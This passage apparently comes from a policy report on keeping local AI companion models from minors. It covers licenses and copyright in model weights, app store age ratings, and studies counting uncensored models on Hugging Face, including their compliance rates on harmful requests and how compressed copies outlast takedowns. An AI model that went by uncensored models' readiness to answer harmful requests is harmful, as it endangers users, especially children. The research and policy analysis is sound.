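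License labels are also unreliable even when someone supplies them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 supply chains from dataset to model to application. In 91,067 of them, about 39%, a dataset or model with an unknown license led to a product with a definite one. An "Apache 2.0" label on a repackaged companion model is therefore weak evidence that nobody upstream set a condition.

### Whether copyright protects weights

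Whether a lost condition can be enforced depends largely on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement even by someone who never agreed to a license, while a contract binds only the people who accepted it. If copyright protects Heron's weights, the laboratory has a claim against the repackager. Otherwise it probably has a claim only against the modifier, who clicked "I accept".

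Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of values in the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning an input into an output. Sancho McCann reached a similar view about Canadian law, and Begoña Gonzalez Otero about EU law. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely, but note that there is no settled precedent.

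The best argument that copyright protects model weights comes from ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though a compiler produces them automatically. Copying a weight file, like copying object code, reproduces all of it exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

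That answer is persuasive for a large general-purpose model but less so for a small fine-tune. A modifier who writes thousands of lines for one character and trains a model until it reproduces many of them has put some human expression into the weights. Henderson and Lemley consider a version of this argument, in which a developer makes a model memorize text the developer owns. They doubt that a large company would use it, because it would help the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books.

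A developer might instead claim copyright in the software that runs the model. This claim fails for most local companions because runner apps use interchangeable engines. PocketPal AI runs Llama and Gemma files with llama.cpp, so its users need no code from Meta or Google.

Companies that write restrictive licenses generally act as if they hold rights in the weights. Meta requires a copyright notice with every copy of Llama 4, but its license grants rights only under "intellectual property or other rights owned by Meta", without specifying what those rights are. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who introduced the OpenRAIL family of use-restricting licenses on Hugging Face's blog in 2022, and Chae and colleagues both favor licenses written specifically for models. Their arguments mainly concern what licenses should do and don't settle whether weights qualify for copyright.

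### Infringement or breach of contract

Even if copyright protected weights, breaking a use condition might not be infringement. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, from covenants, which are promises enforceable only under contract law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source license as conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that infringement requires a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution.

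Meta's license sends every dispute to California courts, and federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit's *MDY* test. Under that test, someone who distributes a Llama fine-tune without the license text probably infringes, because the broken rule concerns distribution. Someone who uses Llama for a prohibited kind of conversation probably only breaches the contract. Meta could then terminate that person's license, as its terms allow after any breach, and treat further copying as infringement.

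Unlike a copyright claim, a contract claim is stronger for enforcing a ban on sexual content than a ban on copying. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and a ban on sexual content looks less like copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced license terms on a database of telephone listings even though copyright didn't protect the listings. Henderson and Lemley report that other appeals courts, especially the Second and Sixth Circuits, have since become more willing to strike down such contracts. They think a narrow set of responsible-use terms may survive.

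The developer would still have to prove that the user agreed. Meta requires a click before people can download Llama from its official pages, and courts usually accept that as consent. Courts are more skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Under Meta's license, using the model is enough to count as agreement, but that clause would be hard to enforce against someone who had never seen it.

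A 15-year-old has an additional defense. Meta's license defines a licensee as someone old enough to give legal consent, so a 15-year-old who clicks "I Accept" may have no license. California law also generally lets minors cancel contracts. These defenses hardly matter to a developer that wants to stop companies from selling companions to children, because it would enforce the license against the company. If a seller like Layla's maker shipped a Llama model, it would be an identifiable business run by adults that had accepted the terms and had something to lose. The license would be most useful against the kind of supplier that the chatbot laws can already reach.

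### Who can sue, and what they could win

Only the developer or another rights holder can enforce the license. A parent who discovers that a teenager's companion runs on a model whose license forbids that use has no claim under the license, because the parent isn't a party to it. Meta's policy lists an email address for reporting violations but doesn't commit the company to acting on them.

Money damages wouldn't give a developer much reason to sue. Contract damages compensate for losses, and Meta loses almost nothing measurable when somebody misuses a model it gives away. Copyright law offers stronger remedies, including court orders to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies. Meta's license also requires users to delete the model once the license ends. But no remedy retrieves a file from an unknown person's phone, and the developer can't check whether someone has deleted it.

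The most practical remedy is a takedown notice, which tells a website to remove material that infringes copyright. In 2023 Meta sent notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. The notices concerned unauthorized distribution and didn't enforce a rule about how people could use the model.

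Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term on a model, and none appears to have done so by December 2026. The two considered image generators a perfect test case, since the licenses of Stable Diffusion models ban harassment and people openly used the models to make fake nude pictures of real women. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites over such pictures in August 2024, but the models' developers didn't sue. Cost can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because some developers are among the richest companies in the world. Developers may also avoid suing because a loss would establish that their licenses are unenforceable.

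Some developers rely on untested terms anyway. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for detecting and repairing damage to a model's safety training, comes with modified models that refuse harmful requests less often than the originals. Its license bans uses that degrade the safety behavior of deployed models. *SafeTune* describes that ban as "the mechanism bounding the dual-use risk", but anyone who ignores it can still load the files.

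### Gated downloads

A gated download requires the user to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before getting the file. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders who need compliance use contracts or gates, since labels don't carry obligations downstream. In the Heron example, a gate would give the laboratory proof that the modifier had agreed to the license and a record of the account that downloaded the model. A gate could also collect the user's age. Meta's form for Llama on Hugging Face has included a date of birth field, which users fill in themselves.

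Gates discourage people. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labeled the topics in 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics in threads about general-purpose language models, more than any other subject, and the barriers were most prominent for Meta's Llama. That figure isn't the share of users who struggle with gates, because people post on these forums when something has gone wrong, and seven of the 21 general-purpose models were Meta's.

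One person who passes the gate and uploads the file again can supply an ungated copy to everyone else. A gate could therefore slow down a teenager looking for the original Heron but not one looking for the compressed Heron Sweetheart. To close that gap, Hugging Face would have to gate every copy. It could do this for exact duplicates, which a computer can recognize automatically, and for modified models whose publishers name the original. A publisher could avoid the gate on a modified model by leaving the original's name out.

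### Standard licenses with use conditions

Chae and colleagues propose replacing open-source licenses on weights with licenses written for models, along with a standard use policy and a safety document that records which models a new model was derived from. OpenRAIL licenses already do some of this. One bars using the model to give medical advice, and a clause barring its use as a romantic companion for minors would fit the same format.

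Standard wording would help because Hugging Face has 162 types of license, and few people can know what each one permits. A repository could recognize a standard clause, copy it automatically to the pages of modified models, and warn a modifier who tried to replace it with "Apache 2.0". A runner app could read the clause from the model file and request the phone's age signal before loading the model.

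A standard clause still wouldn't bind someone who never agreed to it, so the copyright question would remain. Developers would also have to adopt the clause voluntarily, and Google has just moved away from such restrictions. In August 2026 TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported Hugging Face's finding that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licenses. Someone who wants to build an unrestricted companion can start from Gemma 4 or Qwen. The clause would constrain local companions only if the developers of most good small models adopted it, and a company that adopted it alone would mainly lose users to competitors.

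Henderson and Lemley argue that legislators, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private license conditions discourage legitimate research and competition, though they regret that responsible developers have few ways to prevent harm. For example, a ban on removing safety measures would also cover researchers who remove them to test how easily a model loses its safeguards.

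A statute can also strengthen a license. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to mark their systems' output. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not copyright protects the weights.

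A similar rule for companion models could require anyone who modifies a model to keep a license condition about minors, and require repositories to remove copies without it. But the 96-hour deadline starts only when the provider learns of the change, and the laboratory that made Heron may never learn that Heron Sweetheart exists.

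## App store rules and software from outside the stores

Enforcing a license can mean going to court, but an app store can enforce its rules itself. Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can remove them afterwards. Both have rules for chatbots, and Apple's now mention companions. The rules work best on what a developer submits for review, but the model in a local companion is often added later.

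### Apple's rules

Apple calculates an app's age rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. A new category, "Dating and Relationships", leads to a rating of 18+. Under Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, the category includes a persistent character or companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". The category starts on November 16, 2026, and developers must declare by January 12, 2027 whether each of their apps has such features, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of developer announcements.

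The maker of Layla, which the store has listed at 4+, will have to answer too. The app's App Store description advertises role-play with several characters. If any of the supplied characters flirts, the truthful answer is yes and the rating rises to 18+. If only user-written characters flirt, the maker could argue that the app itself includes no romantic companion, but Apple's definition covers "features that enable" such a companion, which seems to include a tool for writing one.

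A companion that acts only as a friend can keep a low age rating because Apple has no category specifically for AI conversation. Its "Messaging and Chat" category covers people talking to each other. An app could therefore carry a 4+ rating even if its character discourages a child from confiding in adults, which SB 1119 requires operators to take measures against.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* separately ban "explicit descriptions" of sexual activity meant to arouse, so the ban covers text as well as pictures. Milder erotic dialogue is allowed but requires an app rating of at least 13+ if infrequent and 18+ if frequent.

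The guidelines also make developers responsible for chatbots that an app offers but that aren't part of the submitted program. The app must filter objectionable material and let users report it. It must also mark any chatbot that exceeds the app's own age rating and use a verified or declared age to keep younger users away from it. If this rule covered downloaded models, PocketPal AI's developer would have to rate and publish an index of everything users can find through the app's Hugging Face search. Apple lists the app anyway, so it probably doesn't apply the rule to downloaded models.

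Another guideline bars apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. Weight files are data, not code, which is presumably why Apple tolerates apps downloading several gigabytes of them after review. Layla's programmable agents, which users write in Python, seem closer to breaking this rule than its models do.

### Google's rules

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to any app in which talking to an AI chatbot is a central feature, with no exception for offline apps. The developer must prevent the chatbot from producing content that Google Play prohibits, such as material that facilitates child abuse. The app must also let users report offensive replies without leaving it. Google Play separately bans apps meant to be sexually gratifying. Like Apple, it also bars apps from downloading executable code from elsewhere.

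These duties fit runner apps poorly. Google holds developers responsible for ensuring that their apps don't generate offensive content, but the developer of a runner app can't ensure that for a model it has never seen. Running a guard model on every reply would help, but it is slow on a phone. The reporting button has a similar problem, because a user who reports a reply sends part of a private chat to a developer who didn't train the model and can do little except hide it from the app's search.

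Google publishes its own app for running models on a device, AI Edge Gallery. In the store description, reproduced in AppGoblin's *Google AI Edge Gallery*, Google invites users to load their own custom models. Google would have difficulty arguing that its policy forbids other developers from offering the same feature.

Android apps get their age ratings from developers' answers to a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which rating authorities run together. In May 2026, Google Play listed *Character AI*, a hosted companion service, with a Teen rating. On Apple's new scale, a companion app that allows romance would get an 18+ rating.

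A high age rating doesn't always stop a teenager from installing an app. Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from getting 18+ apps, but only in the European Economic Area, Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. Apple says that parental controls use its ratings. In California, a 15-year-old whose parents have set no limits may be able to install an app rated 18+.

### Ratings on runner apps

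Runner apps that do much the same thing have very different ratings. PocketPal AI was rated 18+ in May 2026. Locally AI, which runs model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, was rated 13+ in April, according to the App Store's *Locally AI* page. On Android, the app tracker AppBrain's *Google AI Edge Gallery* page lists Google's runner app as "Medium Maturity", a label from an older scale, with about 1.7 million downloads. A little-known app that supplies its own small Qwen models was rated Everyone in July, according to Google Play's *On-Device AI Local LLM* page.

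The developer's caution may explain some of the differences. *Enclave*'s page in Pakistan's App Store lists only infrequent fantasy violence, realistic violence, profanity, horror and drug references. That content would be rated 13+ under Apple's definitions, but the app is rated 18+. 9to5Mac reported in 2025 that developers can set the rating by hand if the automatic one doesn't suit their audience, so Enclave's developer may have raised it. Enclave offers hundreds of open models, and its developer confirmed in reply to an App Store review that users can also download models from Hugging Face inside the app.

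Apple could make these ratings consistent by treating models as it treats web pages. It rates any app with unrestricted web access at least 16+, because users can visit any page. It has no equivalent rule for apps that can load any model. Such a rule would base the rating on what users could load, regardless of the developer's answers about the app as submitted. It would also block teenagers below the age limit who use a local model for homework, along with those who want a romantic companion.

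### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can open Layla, let it download its standard 4 GB model, and talk to the supplied characters. This tests the model the maker's server delivers that day. If the maker later substitutes a more flirtatious model, Apple's October 2026 guideline against adding undisclosed functionality after approval would probably apply, but Apple would have to run the app again to notice the change.

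When a user imports a model, app reviewers may have nothing to notice, because the developer hasn't changed anything. Panda, another runner app, lets users download models elsewhere and import them, according to its App Store description. Arm writes that "Expert Mode" in its AI Chat app on Google Play lets users do the same. A reviewer can confirm that the import feature works and that the app's menus are harmless, but the review doesn't cover the models a teenager loads later.

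Reviewers can also look at advertising, though developers don't always advertise an app the same way everywhere. Private LLM is a paid runner app with its own list of models. Its App Store description, *Discover the Ultimate Privacy-Focused AI Assistant on iOS*, uses the term "AI companion" for the app but doesn't include the word "uncensored". That word does appear in the title of a page on the developer's website, *Private, Uncensored AI Chat for iPhone, iPad, and Mac*. It could refer to models that don't refuse requests, or only mean that the app has no filter.

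Apple is sometimes much stricter. In a rejection message that a developer posted on Apple's forum, the company told the developer not to submit apps with any service that "could be used to create" objectionable content. If Apple applied this standard consistently, it would remove every runner app that accepts imported models. It evidently doesn't, so developers can't be sure when Apple will enforce the standard.

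### Audits of the stores

Nobody appears to have audited the age ratings of companion apps across an entire app store. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) studied the features and policies of five of the most popular companion apps from a new user's perspective and found that the companies take minimal responsibility in their terms and privacy policies. The study left long-term use and adversarial testing for later work, so it can't show how far a companion will go with a persistent teenager.

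Better evidence on enforcement comes from "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude or sexualized pictures of real people. Both stores ban them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched the stores for such apps and found 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Android Authority reported that 38 were in both stores, which makes 64 different apps. After the group shared its list, Google removed 31 and Apple 25, a little over half in each store. (Apple's own count was 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.)

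The age ratings were no more reliable than the bans. One of the apps, DreamFace, was rated 13+ on Google Play and 9+ on the App Store.

The Tech Transparency Project searched again in April. Typing "AI NS" into the App Store brought up a suggested search for an AI tool that makes "nsfw" (sexually explicit) videos from pictures, and 31 of the apps the group identified were rated suitable for minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The group's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven. A Google spokesperson told the group that the IARC, not Google, sets the ratings. Because the IARC bases its ratings on developers' answers, a developer who answers wrongly may face no check until someone complains.

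These audits show that banned AI apps can stay listed until outsiders report them, and that the stores can remove apps quickly once they choose to. The audits can't measure how many banned apps the stores had already kept out. Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues last year, but that figure covers every kind of app, and only Apple can check it.

The audits probably overstate how effective the stores would be at policing local models. The researchers could find nudify apps because those apps advertise what they do. PocketPal AI advertises privacy, so a search for banned features wouldn't find it. An auditor who loaded an uncensored model into it would mostly be testing the model, since any other app that accepts the file would give similar replies. A more useful audit would use a 15-year-old's account, record which runner apps the store lets it install, and check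 whether each app behaves differently for a minor.

### Other marketplaces and direct installation

Apple's guidelines apply in full only to its own store. In the EU, developers can also offer iPhone apps through alternative marketplaces, which other companies run, or from their own websites. Japan and Brazil allow alternative marketplaces too. Apple still gives these apps a lighter review, called notarization, which leaves out many of the content rules. The guidelines as of April 2026 divide like this:

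| Apple's rule | App Store | Alternative distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit sexual material | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Honest answers to the age rating questions | Applies | Applies |
| No downloaded code that changes the app's features | Applies | Applies |
| Filtering and reporting tools for chatbots the app offers | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Age restriction on chatbots above the app's rating | Applies | Applies |

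An explicit companion app that Apple would refuse to sell can therefore reach an iPhone in France, with the label "Unrated". Apple added in October that it would also keep apps that facilitate the exploitation of children out of these channels. A teenager in California can't get such a companion app through the marketplaces, because Apple hasn't opened iPhones there in the same way.

Apple also lets people install apps they have built themselves, and its guidelines suggest this for sharing an app only with family and friends. This requires a Mac, and with a free account the app stops opening after seven days unless the user reinstalls it. Reinstalling weekly is a nuisance for someone who wants a lasting companion, but installing over the old copy keeps the chat log.

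Android has always allowed installation from outside Google Play, usually after a warning. Google's project page for AI Edge Gallery offers an installation file to people without access to Google Play. Small open-source projects also offer their apps this way. One offline chat app, listed on the software directory CodeKK, doesn't request permission to use the internet, so its developer can't receive users' reports or crisis-referral counts through the app.

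Google plans to restrict this route. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones would install only apps whose developers had verified their identity with Google. The rule would start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand and expand from 2027. After open-source developers objected, Google promised to let experienced users accept the risk and install unverified apps. Users would still be able to install unverified apps by cable from a computer, the method Arm's tutorial uses.

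Verification establishes who published an app but doesn't examine what the app does, so a verified hobbyist could still publish a companion with no safeguards. It would mainly help with enforcement, because a state attorney general who couldn't identify an anonymous publisher might get a name from Google if the publisher had completed verification.

### Computers and web pages

Laptop users can install software without going through an app store. Apple's rules for the Mac App Store have stricter wording than those for its iPhone store, since they bar apps from downloading "resources to add functionality", which could describe a model file. But that rule doesn't apply to programs that Mac users install from a developer's website.

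A companion can also run in a web page without being installed. WebGPU, a feature of current browsers, lets a page run calculations on the device's graphics chip. The page downloads the weights into the browser's storage and generates replies on the device, so the messages need not go to a server. Browsers usually allow a page less memory than an app gets, so a page is limited to smaller models. Safari can also delete a site's saved data, including the companion's memory, after a week without a visit.

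No app store reviews a web page that runs a companion model in the browser. Apple's guidelines direct developers who dislike its rules to the open internet and Safari, its own browser. Yet the page's owner has more control than the developer of a downloaded app, because the browser normally fetches the page's code again when the user returns. The owner can add a notice or a timer for everyone overnight, and a parent can block the address. The owner is also more likely to count as an operator under California law than someone who only posts model weights.

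### Which of the three cases a store can stop

A store can block the packaged companion app (case 1). Apple could refuse Layla, require an 18+ rating, or make Layla's maker remove the option to import models. Both stores also require apps to obey local law, a rule Google includes in its *Developer Program Policy*. A state that finds an app in violation of SB 1119 can therefore ask the store to remove it without first proving that the store is an operator. Copies already on phones would keep working, but the maker could no longer update them through the store to add protections.

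In case 2, the store can block the runner app but not the model. Apple or Google could ban model imports or limit them to adults. Either rule would matter more on iPhones in the US, where installing apps from outside the store is difficult, than on Android. Neither company seems to have adopted such a rule, and Google would have to apply it to its own app.

Stores can't control Case 3 because they don't distribute the software. Operating system makers have some power over installed apps, through Google's planned verification or Apple's limits on home-built apps, but these measures don't affect web pages. A 15-year-old who can't install PocketPal AI because of its 18+ rating can still open a page that runs a small model, unless a parent has restricted which sites the phone can visit.

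## Counts of modified models in public repositories

Users of runner apps usually get their models from a public repository such as Hugging Face, which held more than 2 million models in September 2025. Three studies have counted the uncensored models there. Their totals range from about 8,600 to about 12,400, partly because the researchers counted different things, and none of the researchers could see who uses the models. The studies are more useful for explaining how the files spread. In each study, about half or more of the repositories hold compressed copies, the kind of file a phone can run. The people who upload those copies often did not help remove the models' refusals.

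### How the three studies counted

The most recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company used 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for uncensored models. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false hits. That left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 models that blend several others, and 178 sets of harmful training data.

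10a Labs didn't compare GPT-5's sorting with human judgment, so the error rate is unknown. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Laptops can run models of this size, and so can recent high-end phones, though phones run the larger ones more slowly.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models whose pages don't describe them that way. They linked 17,104 language models to the models and datasets used to make them, since a model with an uncensored parent, for example, is probably uncensored too. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models that they had labeled using the models' descriptions. On the labeled models, the classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search.

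Those labels depended on what publishers had written, so the researchers also tested behavior by sending 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models the classifier had flagged. These models answered 69% of the requests on average, while 22 models classed as censored answered 23%.

The classifier flagged 11,598 models in data up to July 2025, far more than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found, partly because Lin and colleagues included copies in their total and partly because they counted any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads on their list, and most of the ten seem to be general-purpose models released with little or no safety training. A teenager who used one of these as a companion would get a model with few safeguards, even though nobody had deliberately removed them.

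Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used the simplest search, collecting 8,608 repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions, up to September 9, 2025. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the total may contain ordinary role-play models that still refuse harmful requests.

Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint.) One unmodified model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments matched Sokhansanj's own on all but one of 300 sampled answers.

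| Study | Data up to | Total | Compressed copies | Behavior tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | 75% | 84 flagged models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 47.5% | 20 modified models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 repositories | 66% | None |

The behavior tests provide little evidence about companions. The smallest model Sokhansanj tested has about 14 billion parameters, more than most phones can run. Size made no clear difference among the models tested, so smaller ones may behave similarly, but Sokhansanj didn't test any. The requests involved topics such as fraud, bias, disinformation and breaches of EU or Chinese rules, but no category covered romance or how a chatbot treats a user who seems to be a child.

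Lin and colleagues' results are slightly more relevant here. Their flagged models answered 40% of the requests for adult content, the lowest rate among 11 categories, and 66% of the requests about child abuse. The censored models answered 15% and 21%, respectively. But each test was a single request with no character description or earlier conversation, so a model playing a girlfriend might well behave differently. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for standard phrases.

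All three totals are probably out of date. 10a Labs found that producers uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month until a new tool automated the process in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The repositories Sokhansanj found made up only about 0.4% of Hugging Face, and their 43 million combined downloads were slightly more than the 38 million for one popular ordinary model.

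### Why copies outlast the original

When Hugging Face deletes a model, it deletes only that repository. Compressed copies are separate files, usually in other people's accounts, and work without the original. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackage them, and only 24% of the producers also repackage. In the earlier fictional example, if Hugging Face deleted Heron Sweetheart, the romantic fine-tune of Heron, the 15-year-old could still download the compressed version through PocketPal AI.

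Compressed copies of models often matter more to phone users than the originals. Sokhansanj found that the most common repository size was 15.8 GB, and a phone with 12 GB of memory can't run a model that size without compression.

Compression doesn't restore a model's refusals. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions, and their answers were almost as harmful.

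10a Labs' figure of 2.4 copies per original is an average, and the copies are spread unevenly. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some presumably had none. Deleting an original with no copies would remove that model from Hugging Face.

One of the three largest repackaging accounts, which had uploaded 936 copies (11% of the total), disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner deleted it. The disappearance didn't affect the accounts that held the original models, and other repackagers may have compressed the same models. 10a Labs states that the account's copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count them. The case illustrates how models can survive a removal, but searching for another copy of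 each of the 936 models would be a better test of how many did.

Regulators have had the same problem with image generators. In 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, wrote to GitHub about an image model that people had used to make child sexual abuse material. The original may have been removed, but eSafety understood that "the same or substantially the same model" was still available, as letters in its *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) show. After another site deleted image models, volunteers re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and indexed the new locations, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

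Copies also spread to other hosts. Lin and colleagues searched five smaller platforms by model name and uploader, and found 33% of their uncensored models on at least one of them. Most were on OpenCSG (2,473) and ModelScope (1,670), and Kaggle had 83. They didn't search a popular registry of ready-to-run models, which 43% of the applications in 10a Labs' study mention in their instructions. Only 14% of the applications point users to direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing models only from Hugging Face would therefore miss the source that many developers recommend.

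Sokhansanj doubts that people use the compressed copies much. They made up 47.5% of the repositories he studied but only 10.1% of the downloads, and he concludes that most downloads are of full-size models that developers want to modify further. But 21.5% of the downloads he tracked came from one account, which is also the largest repackager in 10a Labs' study. Both download figures can be right only if most of that account's downloads were of uncompressed models, which seems unlikely. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabeled models as full-size, so the 10.1% is probably too low.

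### The case for acting on the largest repackagers

Three accounts uploaded 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. The largest uploaded 2,905, and the others 936 and 364. Producers are much more scattered, and 61% of them published only one model. 10a Labs calls repackaging the ecosystem's "narrowest point", because effort directed at a few accounts would affect more of the supply than the same effort directed at producers. The supply may be even more concentrated, since the owner of the smallest of the three accounts claims to be on the largest one's team.

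Sokhansanj also found that twenty accounts received 86% of the downloads he tracked. He suggests that there are few enough large providers to make working with them feasible, though some are known only by a username.

Removing all three accounts would eliminate many copies but leave about 3,960, or 1.1 for each original. The losses would probably fall mostly on obscure models, because several accounts are likely to have repackaged any popular one. A teenager looking for any uncensored model that fits a phone would still have many choices.

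Removing whole accounts would also delete lawful work, since repackagers compress ordinary models too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads. A community account that supplies other developers' models for a desktop runner app received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, ahead of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with 9.6%. That account isn't among the largest repackagers of uncensored models, but its share shows how much ordinary use depends on repackagers.

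The three accounts differ in how much lawful work they contain. The account with 364 uncensored copies has published more than 26,000 models, so deleting it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. 10a Labs estimates that uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 74% of the output of the account that disappeared. These percentages may be too high, because 10a Labs gives 6% for the account with 26,000 models, while its own counts imply 1.4%.

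A host could avoid this damage by removing individual files, but it would first have to identify them. GPT-5 identified such files for 10a Labs, but its error rate is unknown, and each wrongly flagged file would mean deleting someone's lawful conversion. Uncensored models can also have lawful uses. The head of one AI security company told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

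Other people could also take over the work. Compression needs little expertise, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it. The largest account takes requests from users and has about 3,000 discussion threads, so there is visible demand that others could meet. 10a Labs attributes the concentration to practical capacity, such as partly automated processes and a request system. A newcomer would need time to build these, so removing the largest accounts might reduce the supply for a while. The disappearance of the account with 936 copies could have been used to measure this effect, but 10a Labs had already finished collecting data.

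A less drastic measure would be for a repository to copy a model's warnings to every copy of that model, much as it could pass on a standard license clause. 10a Labs identified the origin of the underlying base model for about 94% of its entries, mostly from their descriptions, so Hugging Face could probably label most copies of uncensored models. Repackagers who only want to provide a useful conversion service would have little reason to evade the labels.

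### What the hosts forbid and remove

Hugging Face bans all sexual content involving minors and can remove content or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. Uploaders can complain if they disagree with a decision. The policy requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

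eSafety announced that last requirement in November 2025, after raising concerns with the company about compliance with Australian law. If Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken the new terms, it must enforce them. Otherwise, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed for or promoting the use of language models to create sexual material involving minors. GitHub considers context, including how a project is configured and marketed.

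These policies concern what a model produces and don't set a minimum age for downloading one. A model that plays an adult girlfriend doesn't obviously break either policy. If the user is 15 and the conversation becomes sexual, Hugging Face's phrase "any sexual content involving minors" might cover it, but the host can't see the conversation because it happens on the user's phone.

Uploaders to Hugging Face can tag a model "not for all audiences", which displays an adult content warning when someone opens its page. Visitors can click past the warning, users can turn it off permanently, and Hugging Face doesn't check ages. Lin and colleagues found the tag on only 16.5% of the uncensored models and treated this as evidence of weak moderation by the company. Since the guidelines leave the tag to the uploader, the figure is probably better evidence of how few publishers label their own models.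 Someone who searches from inside a runner app might never see the warning.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that Hugging Face took down models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. Other investigations found material that appeared to break the company's ban on sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

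Those image tools should be easier to police than companions. Some carry a real person's name, and a moderator can test an image editor with one photograph. A companion model may have an innocuous description, and its behavior may become clear only after a long conversation. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face's moderators depend on user reports to find inappropriate models. They sent their findings to Hugging Face and the five smaller hosts, and two of the smaller hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements. OpenCSG had more of the uncensored models than any of the other four, and WiseModel had one.

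Australia has gone further than most countries in regulating hosts. Its 2024 standard on the most serious material applies to any service that lets users upload models and has distributing them as one of its purposes. GitHub argued that it isn't such a service because it blocks ordinary files above 100 MiB. The regulator, eSafety, replied that a service can qualify even if it is badly suited to distributing models, and that the standard also covers code and documentation. GitHub then objected that a company can't detect misuse of models it doesn't run.

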